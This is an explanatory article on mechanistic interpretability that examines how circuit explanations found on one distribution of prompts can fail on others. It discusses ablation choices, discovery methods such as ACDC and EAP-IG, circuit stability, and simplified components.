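# How far circuit explanations hold beyond the states they were found on

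## Circuits, states and the two distributions

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by studying the computations inside it. One of its main products is the circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers say produces a particular behaviour. Circuits are attractive because they are small. A language model may have tens of thousands of internal connections, and if a few hundred of them produce the model's behaviour on a task, a person can study those and ignore the rest. But researchers find and score a circuit on one collection of inputs, and the people who later rely on it often care about different inputs.

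Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe a circuit that did well on one set of prompts and poorly on another, although a human reader would call both sets the same task. The prompts list objects in boxes (the key is in box D, the rose is in box C, and so on) and end with "Box D contains the", where the model should supply "key". From 600 prompts whose answer was the first object in the list, they found a circuit with 5% of the connections in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model from Alibaba. On fresh prompts of the same kind the circuit scored 0.93, where 1 means that it does as well as the full model and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. On prompts whose answer was the eighth object it scored 0.27. The first score alone would have badly overstated how well the circuit explains the model's recall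 of box contents on the second set. In the same experiments, circuits for a sequence-copying task did carry over between all the variants that Rai and colleagues built.

A state is the input a network receives when it acts or predicts, such as a prompt, a board position, or an agent's observation together with its history. The discovery distribution, d, is the distribution of states on which researchers found the circuit and first scored it. The target distribution, q, is the distribution of states where someone relies on the circuit. In the box example, d consists of first-object prompts, and the problem arises when q includes eighth-object prompts.

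### Taking a circuit out of a network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP block (a small feed-forward network), which transforms the information at each position. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which all later components read. So one can draw the network as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge from each node to every later node that receives its output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model OpenAI released in 2019. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the inputs to the output.

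Researchers use activation patching to test whether a component matters. The method takes three runs of the network. In the clean run, the network processes the prompt of interest, and researchers store every component's output. In the corrupted run, it processes a near-copy of the prompt that lacks the crucial information. For example, Hanna and colleagues pair "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", with "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". In the patched run, researchers repeat one of these runs but replace one component's output with its value from the other, then let the network recompute everything downstream. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that putting a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary, while putting a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient.

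Testing a whole circuit means ablating everything outside it at once, that is, replacing those outputs with stand-ins. In the version that Hanna and colleagues use, node v receives

Σ_u [ i(u,v) · z_u + (1 − i(u,v)) · z′_u ]

where z_u is the output of an earlier node u in the current run, z′_u is its output in the corrupted run, and i(u,v) is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. With every edge in the circuit this is the ordinary clean run, and with none it is the corrupted run.

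The stand-in can come from a single corrupted prompt, but it can also be zero or the component's average output over a set of reference prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that using an average or a corrupted output removes only the information that varies across the reference prompts and leaves in place whatever is constant. If every reference prompt calls for a name, the circuit can leave out the components that make the model output a name without lowering the score. Under zero ablation, the circuit would have to include them. The measurement therefore also depends on the distribution of reference prompts, and someone who moves from d to q has to decide whether to change that distribution as well.

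### The running example: indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in a language model, the one for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A three-step algorithm solves the task: find all the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

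Wang and colleagues matched these steps to kinds of attention head. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first, and record the repetition and its location. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move that signal to the end of the sentence and reduce the name mover heads' attention to "John". The name mover heads then copy the name they still attend to. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The other classes include induction heads, which supply the repetition signal by a second route, negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely, and backup name movers, which take over when an experimenter knocks out the regular ones.

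Wang and colleagues defined the discovery distribution explicitly, by writing 15 sentence templates and filling them with random names, places and objects. They scored outputs by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The full model averaged 3.56 and scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. To test the circuit alone, they replaced all activations outside it with averages over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The average logit difference was then 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance.

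### From an average to a single state

That 87% is a measure of faithfulness: how closely the circuit, with everything outside it ablated, reproduces the full model's output. It is an average over d, and the dependence on d goes deep. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that work of this type defines a capability as a dataset of queries, and counts a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. (Other work looks for a circuit for one input at a time.)

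Comparing two averages can also hide errors that cancel. If the circuit overshoots the model on half the prompts and undershoots on the other half, the averages may match exactly. Miller and colleagues re-measured the IOI circuit prompt by prompt and found something similar. The middle half of the scores spanned a range of up to 50%, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Some of that spread comes from the arithmetic. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a per-prompt ratio becomes extremely large whenever the model's own score is close to zero, even if the circuit has no major defect. It recommends summing the scores before dividing, which reduces the effect of outliers but no longer shows how the circuit performs on single prompts.

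A measure without a denominator avoids the difficulty. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities for the next token and the circuit's. For a state s, call this the disagreement:

l(s) = Σ_y M(y|s) · log [ M(y|s) / C(y|s) ]

Here M(y|s) is the probability that the full model gives to token y, and C(y|s) is the circuit's. The disagreement is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows without limit as the circuit's probability for a token that is likely under the full model approaches zero. When the stand-ins come from a random corrupted prompt, l(s) also depends on that prompt, and one can average over the draws. For the IOI circuit, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso computed the divergence on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and found a mean of 5.15 and a maximum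 of 14.64. Their test was harsher than those in earlier work because the corrupted prompt could differ from the clean one in place and object as well as in names.

With l(s) in hand, the two quantities at issue are

L(d) = Σ_s d(s) · l(s)  and  L(q) = Σ_s q(s) · l(s).

Researchers measure L(d), but the person who relies on the circuit needs to know L(q), and without a further assumption L(d) puts no limit on L(q). Suppose a circuit has a disagreement of 0.1 on every state that d can produce and 10 on all other states. Then L(d) is 0.1. If q puts 1% of its weight on the other states, L(q) is about 0.2, and if q puts half its weight there, L(q) is 5.05. Replacing the 10 with 1,000 would leave L(d) at 0.1, because d never produces those states. A held-out test set does not help, since it normally comes from d as well.

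Giving the missing states a little probability under d only weakly limits the disagreement on them. Since l(s) is never negative, l(s) ≤ L(d)/d(s) for every state s with nonzero probability. If a state has a one-in-a-million chance under d and L(d) is 0.1, the disagreement on that state can be as high as 100,000. A sample of a thousand prompts would also almost certainly miss that state.

The missing assumption can be about the distributions, namely that d covers every state q can produce. We can then reweight the old measurements by how much more likely each state is under q than under d. The assumption can instead be about the network, for instance that it computes its answer the same way on both sets of states and that the circuit has captured this computation.

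### Where states come from

With templates, researchers decide what d contains. With an agent, the agent's own behaviour helps to decide. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Let a policy π act in an environment and the result is a trajectory: a state, an action, the next state, the next action, and so on. Over trajectories of T steps, the policy's state distribution is

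d_π(s) = (1/T) Σ_t Pr(s_t = s when π chooses the actions).

Two policies in the same environment can have very different state distributions. A cautious chess player and a reckless one will each soon reach positions that the other never sees. A language model generating text is also a policy, with each new token as an action and the text so far as the state. After a few hundred tokens, most of the state is the model's own writing, which no set of 15 templates resembles. Editing a model based on a circuit changes the policy and therefore the states it reaches, so relying on the circuit can itself change q.

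There are three common ways to obtain states for a test. On-policy states arise when the model under study chooses the actions itself. If q is the model's ordinary use, the average disagreement over these states estimates L(q) directly, though rare states will hardly appear. Random states come from a rule that ignores the model's outputs, such as playing random legal moves or sampling random tokens. They include states that the model's own actions would rarely reach, many of which have no practical importance. Adversarial states come from a search for high l(s). The highest value found is a lower bound on the maximum disagreement, but it doesn't measure how often such states occur.

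### Three claims about a circuit

People who say that a circuit "explains" a behaviour may mean that its output matches the model's, that it works by the same mechanism as the model, or that it is the only circuit that fits. Each claim needs different evidence and has different implications for whether the explanation still holds when we move from d to q.

Matching output is the weakest of them, and even this depends on how one measures it. Ablation changes the inputs that the remaining components receive, so a circuit can score well because it happens to work with the replacement values. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four discovery methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score, measured by KL divergence, agreed less often with the full model's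 answers on held-out prompts. Some of these misrankings are to be expected, because a tiny shift in probabilities can change the answer when two candidates are nearly tied. But when Geng and colleagues restored selected signals from the intact model, this corrected 96 of 100 misrankings. They had chosen those 100 because they were persistent, so the result shows that ablation contributes to the problem, but not how much of it ablation explains.

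A circuit can also match the output and miss part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two identical sub-circuits and answers if either one fires. Either sub-circuit alone is perfectly faithful, yet the model uses both. They therefore proposed a stricter test, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike when the same components are knocked out of both. Their IOI circuit passed when they chose the components at random or by class, but when they searched for the set that would make the two differ most, the gap rose to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A circuit can also reach the right answer through a mechanism the full model doesn't use. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) found that the ablated IOI circuit outperforms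 the full model on prompts that repeat both names, because the ablation creates a shortcut.

Only the mechanism claim could justify expecting a circuit that matches the model on d to match it on q too. If the circuit captures how the model computes its answer, and the model computes it the same way on q, the match should persist. Each condition needs separate evidence, which a high score on d does not provide.

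Even a tiny network can have many circuits that explain the same behaviour equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then tried every possible sub-network. Eighty-five of them reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and the neurons in each could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 different ways on average. These are toy models, and the number of interpretations fell when one network had to learn several functions at once. However, XOR has only four inputs apart from added noise, so the 85 circuits were tested on every case, whereas in a language model d covers only a small fraction of the possible states. Circuits that score equally on d may score differently on q, and no score on d can show which of them to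 trust.

Different circuits can still reflect the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models (open research models, here with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), using sets of prompts that differed only in how common their words were. The lists of edges differed from set to set, but the edges found for only one set generally worked on the others, and in every model but the smallest a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, they trained small models that followed two separate rules, and the same tests detected the difference. So a change in the list of edges between d and q is weak evidence that the network computes differently on the two. Similar lists are also weak evidence that it computes the same way, because Hanna and colleagues found that circuits with equally high overlap with a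 reference circuit could differ in how faithful they were.

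## How the discovery distribution decides which components are kept

Edges are missing from a circuit because removing them had too small an effect to pass a cut-off, on average over the discovery prompts and with one choice of stand-in values. The model may still use those edges. Different prompts, stand-in values or cut-offs can give a different list of edges for the same network.

### Removing edges one at a time

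*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which automates the patching experiments that researchers had run by hand. The researcher supplies prompts x_1 to x_n that elicit the behaviour, a corrupted prompt x′_i to pair with each x_i, and a threshold τ. The algorithm then runs as follows.

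1. Start with H, the full graph of the model, and go through its nodes from the output back towards the input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one by one. Remove an edge provisionally by giving it the value it had on the corrupted prompt.
3. Run the pruned graph on all n prompts and compute its average KL divergence from the full model.
4. If the average has risen by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.

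In symbols, ACDC removes edge e if

D(H without e) − D(H) < τ, where D(H) = (1/n) Σ_i KL[ M(x_i) ‖ H(x_i, x′_i) ].

D(H) is the average disagreement L(d), estimated from n prompts. The discovery distribution determines which prompts are used, and a component that none of them activates has no effect to measure. It also determines the corrupted prompts. If an edge carries the same value on x_i and x′_i, removing it adds no disagreement on that prompt, however much the model depends on that value. Averaging weights each kind of prompt by its share of the sample, and τ sets how large the weighted effect must be for a component to be kept.

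On a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But Conmy and colleagues found that the results were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts and, in one case, to the order in which the algorithm visited the edges. On the IOI task, ACDC missed the negative name movers when it optimised the logit difference, because removing a head that lowers the right answer's score increases that difference. When it used KL divergence instead, it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

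The sample is usually small too. ACDC has to run the network separately for every candidate edge, and *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* puts ACDC's practical limit at a few hundred prompts.

### Scoring every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids most of that cost by estimating the effect of each patch from a gradient. For an edge from node u to node v, the score on one prompt s is

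(z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L(s)

where z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, L is a loss (usually the task metric with its sign reversed), and ∇_v L(s) measures how fast the loss changes as v's input changes. Two forward passes and one backward pass score every edge in the model.

The estimate fails where the gradient is flat. If a small change in v's input does nothing but a full replacement would change the answer, EAP gives the edge a score near zero. Hanna and colleagues therefore proposed EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. It blends the token embeddings of the corrupted prompt, s′, and the clean prompt, s, in m proportions and averages the gradient over the blends:

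(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_k ∇_v L( s′ + (k/m)(s − s′) ).

They found that five integration steps (m = 5) were enough for EAP-IG. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP too low. EAP-IG scored that edge highly and avoided the failure. But on IOI, measured by logit difference, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 0.6 of the model's performance, while circuits built from actual patching effects passed 0.8.

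After scoring each prompt, the researcher averages the scores over the dataset, keeps a chosen number of edges with large absolute averages, and drops any edge left without a path from input to output. The cut-off is now a rank, so whether an edge is kept depends on how the other edges score. Because the averaging comes before the absolute value, an edge that raises the loss on half of the prompts and lowers it equally on the other half scores zero. Rai and colleagues object that this workflow does not test whether the model processes all the prompts in the same way, and that it could not return two circuits if the model processed them differently. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a newer method, relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal but still multiplies it by the difference between clean and corrupted activations, so it depends on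 the choice of prompts in the same way.

### A component that matters on one state in a thousand

Suppose a component has no effect on 99.9% of discovery states, but on the other 0.1%, ablating it changes the output by a KL divergence of 3 nats (natural-log units). That is roughly the divergence when the model is certain of a token to which the circuit gives a 5% chance. The mean effect is 0.001 × 3 = 0.003, which is below a threshold of τ = 0.01, so ACDC removes the component. If the circuit is otherwise perfect, its average loss L(d) is 0.003, which makes it look excellent.

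If someone relies on the circuit where such states make up 5.4% of the target distribution, L(q) is 0.054 × 3 = 0.162, which is 54 times as high as during discovery. The disagreement on the affected states is still 3, so the increase comes entirely from their larger share.

A component that changes the output by δ nats on a fraction p of the discovery states is kept only if p·δ is at least τ. At τ = 0.01, a 3-nat effect has to occur on at least one state in 300. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) used τ = 0.03 in an ACDC search for the IOI circuit, which would require the same effect on at least one state in 100. An edge that shifts the output by only 0.02 nats, but does so on every state, would be kept at τ = 0.01. Reducing τ to 0.003 would keep a component with a 3-nat effect on one state in 1,000, but it would also keep every other edge with an average effect of that size, making the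 circuit larger and therefore less useful.

These omissions can add up, because ACDC limits how much each removal raises L(d), but not the total increase. Removing thirty components like this one, each needed on a different 0.1% of states, would add only 0.09 to L(d). The circuit would be wrong by 3 nats on 3% of the discovery states.

With a finite sample, chance also matters. A set of 200 prompts has an 82% probability of containing none of the rare states, in which case the component's measured effect is exactly zero. In the other 18% of cases at least one rare state turns up, the measured mean is 0.015 or more, and ACDC keeps the component. Two researchers who follow the same procedure could publish different circuits. A larger sample would settle the matter in the wrong direction: among 10,000 prompts there would be about ten rare states, the measured mean would be close to 0.003, and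 ACDC would almost certainly remove the component. More data from d makes the circuit more reproducible and the omission more certain. (The same arithmetic applies to transcoders and other simplified replacements for components, whose training error is also an average.)

Attribution methods can miss the component for the same reason. Even if the gradient estimate is exact, the component's average score is only 0.003, and it is ranked against edges that have a small effect on every prompt.

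### What the ablation leaves in place

The replacement values matter as much as the prompts. Miller and colleagues listed six choices that define an ablation, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, which replacement values to use, and at which token positions to use them. No two of the seven earlier projects they compared had made the same choices. They then re-tested the IOI circuit, without changing it, under different ablations. Its published score of 87% came from replacing nodes outside the circuit with averages. Ablating edges instead gave substantially higher scores. When they respected the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit did better than the full model. Using outputs from single corrupted prompts gave lower scores than using averages, and so did ablating at every token position.

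Miller and colleagues argue that no single one of these scores is the right one. Their example is a tiny transformer whose correct algorithm is known, because the software tool Tracr compiled it from a program. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the tokens' positions, which the model needs for counting and which are the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with its value on another input therefore changes nothing, but replacing it with zero removes the position information and makes the model fail. Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit but searched with corrupted inputs, so ACDC seemed to perform poorly. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly.

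The choice of ablation therefore determines whether a circuit has to include the parts of the task that stay constant across d, and those parts may well vary across q. Suppose every discovery prompt and every corrupted prompt is in English. An edge that carries information about which language to use can then be left out without lowering the circuit's score. If someone tests the circuit on French prompts but still ablates with activations from English prompts, later components receive the wrong language information. If they ablate with activations from French prompts instead, the circuit may score well again, but only because the ablation supplies the missing information.

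The direction of patching also affects which components are kept. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) consider two components that feed a third through an OR gate, so either one is enough to activate it. Most discovery methods put corrupted values into a clean run. Corrupting one of the two inputs then has no effect, because the other still works. ACDC removes whichever input it tests first and keeps the other, which has become necessary. EAP scores each edge with the other intact and may miss both. Putting clean values into a corrupted run identifies both inputs to an OR gate but fails on AND gates, where restoring only one input has no effect.

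Chen and colleagues ran three discovery methods on GPT-2 small with 30 random seeds each, first with corrupted values only and then with both directions combined. At 1,000 edges on the IOI task, two circuits from the one-directional version of ACDC differed on average by about 22 more edges than two from the combined version. For Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep by gradient descent, they differed by about 90 more. The combined circuits were no more faithful, so a faithfulness score on the discovery states would not have revealed the paths missing from the one-directional circuits. Those paths can matter on the target states. Suppose both inputs to an OR gate work on the discovery states but only one works on the target states. The search order or the random seed determines which input a circuit keeps, and a circuit that keeps only the other input will fail on the target states.

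The IOI circuit's scores vary widely between single prompts, and this spread remained when *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* tested whether averaging over prompts was the cause by finding a separate circuit for each one. For one subject–verb prompt, a 31-edge circuit missed the model's behaviour by 27%, while a larger circuit for the same prompt missed by around 8,000%. Near-zero denominators again explain most of these extremes, which makes this apparent sensitivity less worrying. The raw gap between circuit and model tended to be larger on prompts where the model responded strongly, so ranking prompts by normalised score can misidentify which ones have the biggest errors.

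### How much the circuit changes with the sample

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat discovery as an estimation problem. Let S(e, x, x′) be the change in the task metric when edge e takes its value from the corrupted prompt x′ while the model runs on x. The quantity that discovery methods implicitly aim at is the mean of this effect over the discovery distribution,

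μ_e = E[ S(e, x, x′) ].

Researchers cannot compute μ_e exactly for a large distribution, so they estimate it from a sample and apply a selection rule to the estimates. The resulting circuit depends on the sample and the rule as well as the model.

Méloux and colleagues tested how much the discovered circuit depends on the dataset. They ran EAP-IG on three tasks (IOI, subject–verb agreement and greater-than) in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They made 100 bootstrap datasets by resampling the original prompts with replacement, and repeated discovery on each. They also generated new datasets for the same tasks and paraphrased the prompts. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, and recorded how often a circuit's answer differed from the model's.

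| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard index | Prompts where circuit and model differ |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 44.0% |
| New datasets for the same task | 0.790 | 30.0% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15.0% |

For two circuits of 100 edges each, an index of 0.561 means they share about 72 edges, and 0.8 means they share about 89. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 under bootstrap resampling for calling a circuit stable. Their own experiments averaged well below that, and the Llama models varied more than GPT-2 small.

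The order of the rows is surprising, because a new dataset should contain about as much sampling noise as a bootstrap dataset of the same size. Noise alone therefore doesn't explain why the new datasets gave more consistent circuits. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism may be more robust to changes of wording than the individual edges are to sampling. The paraphrase row is also not quite comparable with the others, because the researchers did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, circuits for that task disagreed with the model on about three quarters of prompts, so leaving the task out probably makes the 15% too favorable.

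They traced part of the instability to variation in the effects across prompts. In GPT-2 small, they computed S exactly for each prompt and found that an edge's effect typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP's approximate scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging makes this variation a minor problem for most edges, since an average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of only about 3% of the mean even when the standard deviation equals the mean. The edges most likely to be kept in some circuits and dropped from others are those near the cut-off and those with rare effects. For the hypothetical component that matters on one state in a thousand, the standard deviation is about 32 times the mean, so even with 1,000 prompts the standard error is as large as the mean.

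Changing the analyst's settings had a larger effect than changing the data. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG for the greater-than task combined scores differently and used different stand-ins. One gave a circuit of 28 edges and the other a circuit of 10, with only three edges in common, yet their outputs differed from the model's on similar shares of prompts, 19% and 20% respectively. Méloux and colleagues also corrupted inputs by adding random noise to the token embeddings of GPT-2 small, and found that the circuit changed with the strength of the noise.

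These circuits were very small, though. For IOI in the same Llama model, they had between 3 and 12 edges and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges have a Jaccard index of only 0.71. Some of the measured instability may therefore come from the circuits being too small to explain the behaviour.

Other results are more favourable. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper on a software toolkit for circuit discovery, describes EAP, EAP-IG and a related method as producing highly stable circuits when the data are resampled. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* attributes some of the instability to the way EAP-IG weights its gradients. EAP-IG weights every step between the corrupted and clean inputs equally, even though an edge's activation may change very little on one step and a lot on the next. The paper proposes CEAP,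 which weights each gradient by how much the activation changes on that step. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with similar faithfulness.

The scores can also be more stable than the lists of edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that attribution scores had cosine similarities of about 0.95 to 0.99 (1 means the scores are proportional) between the sets of prompts whose edge lists had differed. They computed the lists with ACDC and the scores with EAP-IG, so the comparison isn't exact, but it fits the explanation that a cut-off turns small score differences into the presence or absence of an edge.

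Several researchers now propose selecting for stability. *CIRCUS* (2026) runs discovery under many settings, counts how often each edge is kept, and sorts edges into core, contingent and noise. Méloux and colleagues suggest that future algorithms could penalise edges whose effects vary a lot between prompts, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees of stability under limited edits to the dataset. Selecting for stability is sensible if the aim is a circuit that other researchers can reproduce, but it can be counterproductive for someone worried about rare states. In a sweep over thresholds, the one-in-a-thousand component would be kept only at 0.003 and below, so it would probably be classed as noise. A variance penalty would count against it too, because an effect that is zero on almost every prompt and large on a few has a very high variance relative to its mean.

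### Ablations that cancel each other

A circuit can also omit a component that has a large effect on every discovery state. Suppose that component A raises the logit difference by 2 on every discovery prompt and component B lowers it by 2. Zeroing either one alone changes the logit difference by 2, but zeroing both leaves it unchanged, so a method that searches for the smallest faithful circuit may drop both. Even a prompt-by-prompt check on d then finds no error. If A still adds 2 on the target states but B is inactive there, the circuit's logit difference is 2 too low on all of them.

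ACDC would keep this pair, because it tests one edge at a time and the first removal would exceed the threshold. It can still accumulate small errors that offset each other, since a removal that happens to correct an earlier error lowers the average divergence and passes at any threshold. Methods that learn a mask carry a greater risk. They give each component or edge a number between 0 and 1 and adjust all the numbers together by gradient descent to match the target output with as few components as possible, so they can remove A and B together. A large network has an enormous number of possible subsets, and some may give the desired output through a coincidence among the ablations.

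Conmy and colleagues saw a hint of this in 2023 when they ran discovery methods on a "reset" copy of a network, which could no longer do the task. Subnetwork Probing, a mask-learning method, still found subgraphs with improved scores, especially with zero ablation. So did a method that ranks attention heads by importance, which suggests that learned masks are not the only source of the problem. All the methods did significantly better on the trained network, so they were also detecting structure the network had learned.

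In 2026, researchers experimented on weight-sparse transformers, which are small language models trained so that only a small fraction of their weights are nonzero, in the hope that their circuits will be easier to read. They pruned such a model on the task of continuing a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name, and about 10 nodes were enough for a low loss. Then they replaced the targets with nonsense, "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, and pruned the model again. This time they found about 30 nodes that gave the nonsense answer more than 95% of the time. The larger number shows that the method does respond to what the model has learned, but it still found a tiny circuit for a behaviour that the full model lacks.

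A second experiment shows how this can affect a circuit's behavior outside d. The prompts mentioned two people of opposite genders, and the correct pronoun matched the first person. A circuit can solve this by using the first name, or by using the second and giving the opposite pronoun. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starting points, 77 reached a low loss. On new prompts with two people of the same gender, many of those 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero because they used the second rule. The full model was right on 81% of these new prompts, so it could not have been relying on that rule.

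Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size, causes some of the distortion. Pruning shrinks the stream, so the final rescaling magnifies whatever the circuit still writes, and a component that contributes little in the full model can determine the answer alone. Holding the scales at their original values prevents this, and circuits must then be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the scales improved the results on same-gender prompts in the larger of two models and worsened them in the smaller one.

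The main remedy that researchers have proposed is to ablate a random subset of the components outside the circuit on each test, instead of all of them at once. In the example with A and B, suppose each is ablated independently with probability one half. The output is unchanged when both or neither are ablated, but it is off by 2 when only one is, which happens half the time. The average absolute error therefore rises from 0 to 1, which favors keeping both components. A stricter version searches adversarially for the subset that does the most damage, and would find the error of 2 directly. This search has to be restricted, because it could otherwise break a good circuit by exploiting random noise on individual prompts. One restriction is to require a single subset for a whole batch of prompts.

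Partial ablation helps only where the discovery prompts bring out each component's effect separately. The component that matters on one state in a thousand has no other component cancelling its effect, so partial ablation doesn't make it easier to detect. If a random half of the tests leave it running, its expected contribution to the error falls from 0.003 to 0.0015.

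## How simplified components can match on one distribution and diverge on another

After pruning, an attention head in the circuit still compares long vectors and an MLP block still has thousands of neurons, so researchers often replace both with simpler versions that a person can read. They fit these versions to activations from a sample of states. The discovery distribution therefore affects both which components are kept, through pruning by average effect, and how those components are simplified. The fitting can cause errors even when the circuit includes everything the model uses.

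### What researchers fit, and to what

An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector at each position, and each query attends most to the keys that match it best. To simplify a head by projection, researchers collect these vectors from a sample of inputs, use singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions that account for most of their squared length, and keep only the first k. K-means clustering instead picks k centres that minimise the average squared distance from each vector to its nearest centre, then replaces each vector with its nearest centre. The head can then be described by a table showing which query clusters attend to which key clusters.

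Transcoders replace MLP blocks. A transcoder is a wide network with many hidden units, called features, of which only a few are active on any one token. Training minimises

E_d[ ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ · S(x) ]

where x is the MLP's input, T(x) is the transcoder's output, S(x) is a penalty that grows with the number or strength of the active features, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. (A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is similar but reconstructs its own input, so it describes what the activations contain, not what the layer computes.) *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives the aim as "input-invariant" circuit analysis, meaning a description of how the MLP behaves in general and not only on one prompt.

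All of these methods minimise the average error in the activations over the fitting sample, not the error in the model's answer. Suppose one direction accounts for 0.1% of the squared length of a head's keys on d. A projection can delete that direction with almost no increase in the measured error, even if the model relies on it to choose between two answers on q.

### Brackets and computer code

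Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this on small transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. They trained the models on 200,000 sentences of balanced brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to 10 levels deep. They scored the models on closing brackets at least 10 positions after the matching opening bracket, where the model has to work out which type to close. In the trained models, the first layer seemed to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second seemed to use that depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

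Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's attention and compared the result with the full model on several test sets of 20,000 sentences each. A sentence's "pattern" is its sequence of opening and closing brackets, regardless of bracket type.

| Test sentences | Full model's accuracy | Projection from 32 to 4 dimensions | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns from the training set, with other bracket types | 100% | Same prediction as the model almost every time | Close match |
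| New patterns | Nearly 100% | Considerably less agreement | Close match |
| Nesting at least 10 levels deep | About 75% | Less agreement | Less agreement, but slightly more accurate than the model |

On familiar patterns, the head appears to need only four dimensions. On new patterns, the full model was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often gave different outputs. Clustering produced the same kind of gap. The errors suggest that the simplified head preserved whether the depth is odd or even, one of the most prominent features in the keys and queries, but lost some of the finer information about depth. In these errors, its attention usually landed too early, an even number of positions from the right bracket.

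Almost every new sentence drawn from the training distribution has a pattern that the training set lacks, because so many patterns are possible. Friedman and colleagues got nearly the same results on these sentences as on long sentences with new patterns. The test on familiar patterns was the unusual one, because those patterns occurred only in sentences of up to 30 symbols. Length alone does not explain the gap, since it also appeared on new patterns of at most 32 symbols. So we can overrate a simplified component even within d, by scoring it on an easy part.

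Even a projection to eight dimensions did poorly on some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the model handled well. The projection reproduced the model's mistakes at shallower depths but not beyond depth ten.

One-hot attention failed in the other direction. The full model's second layer puts almost all of its attention on one bracket, so a natural simplification is to put all of it there. The simplified version matched the full model on every test set except the deep one, where it did slightly better, particularly at the greatest depths. The full model sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but gave others enough to get the answer wrong, and the simplification removed that interference. Someone who relied on the one-hot version would therefore overestimate how well the full model handles deep nesting. One-hot attention requires no fitting data, so fitting to a narrow sample is not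 the only way a simplified component can go wrong.

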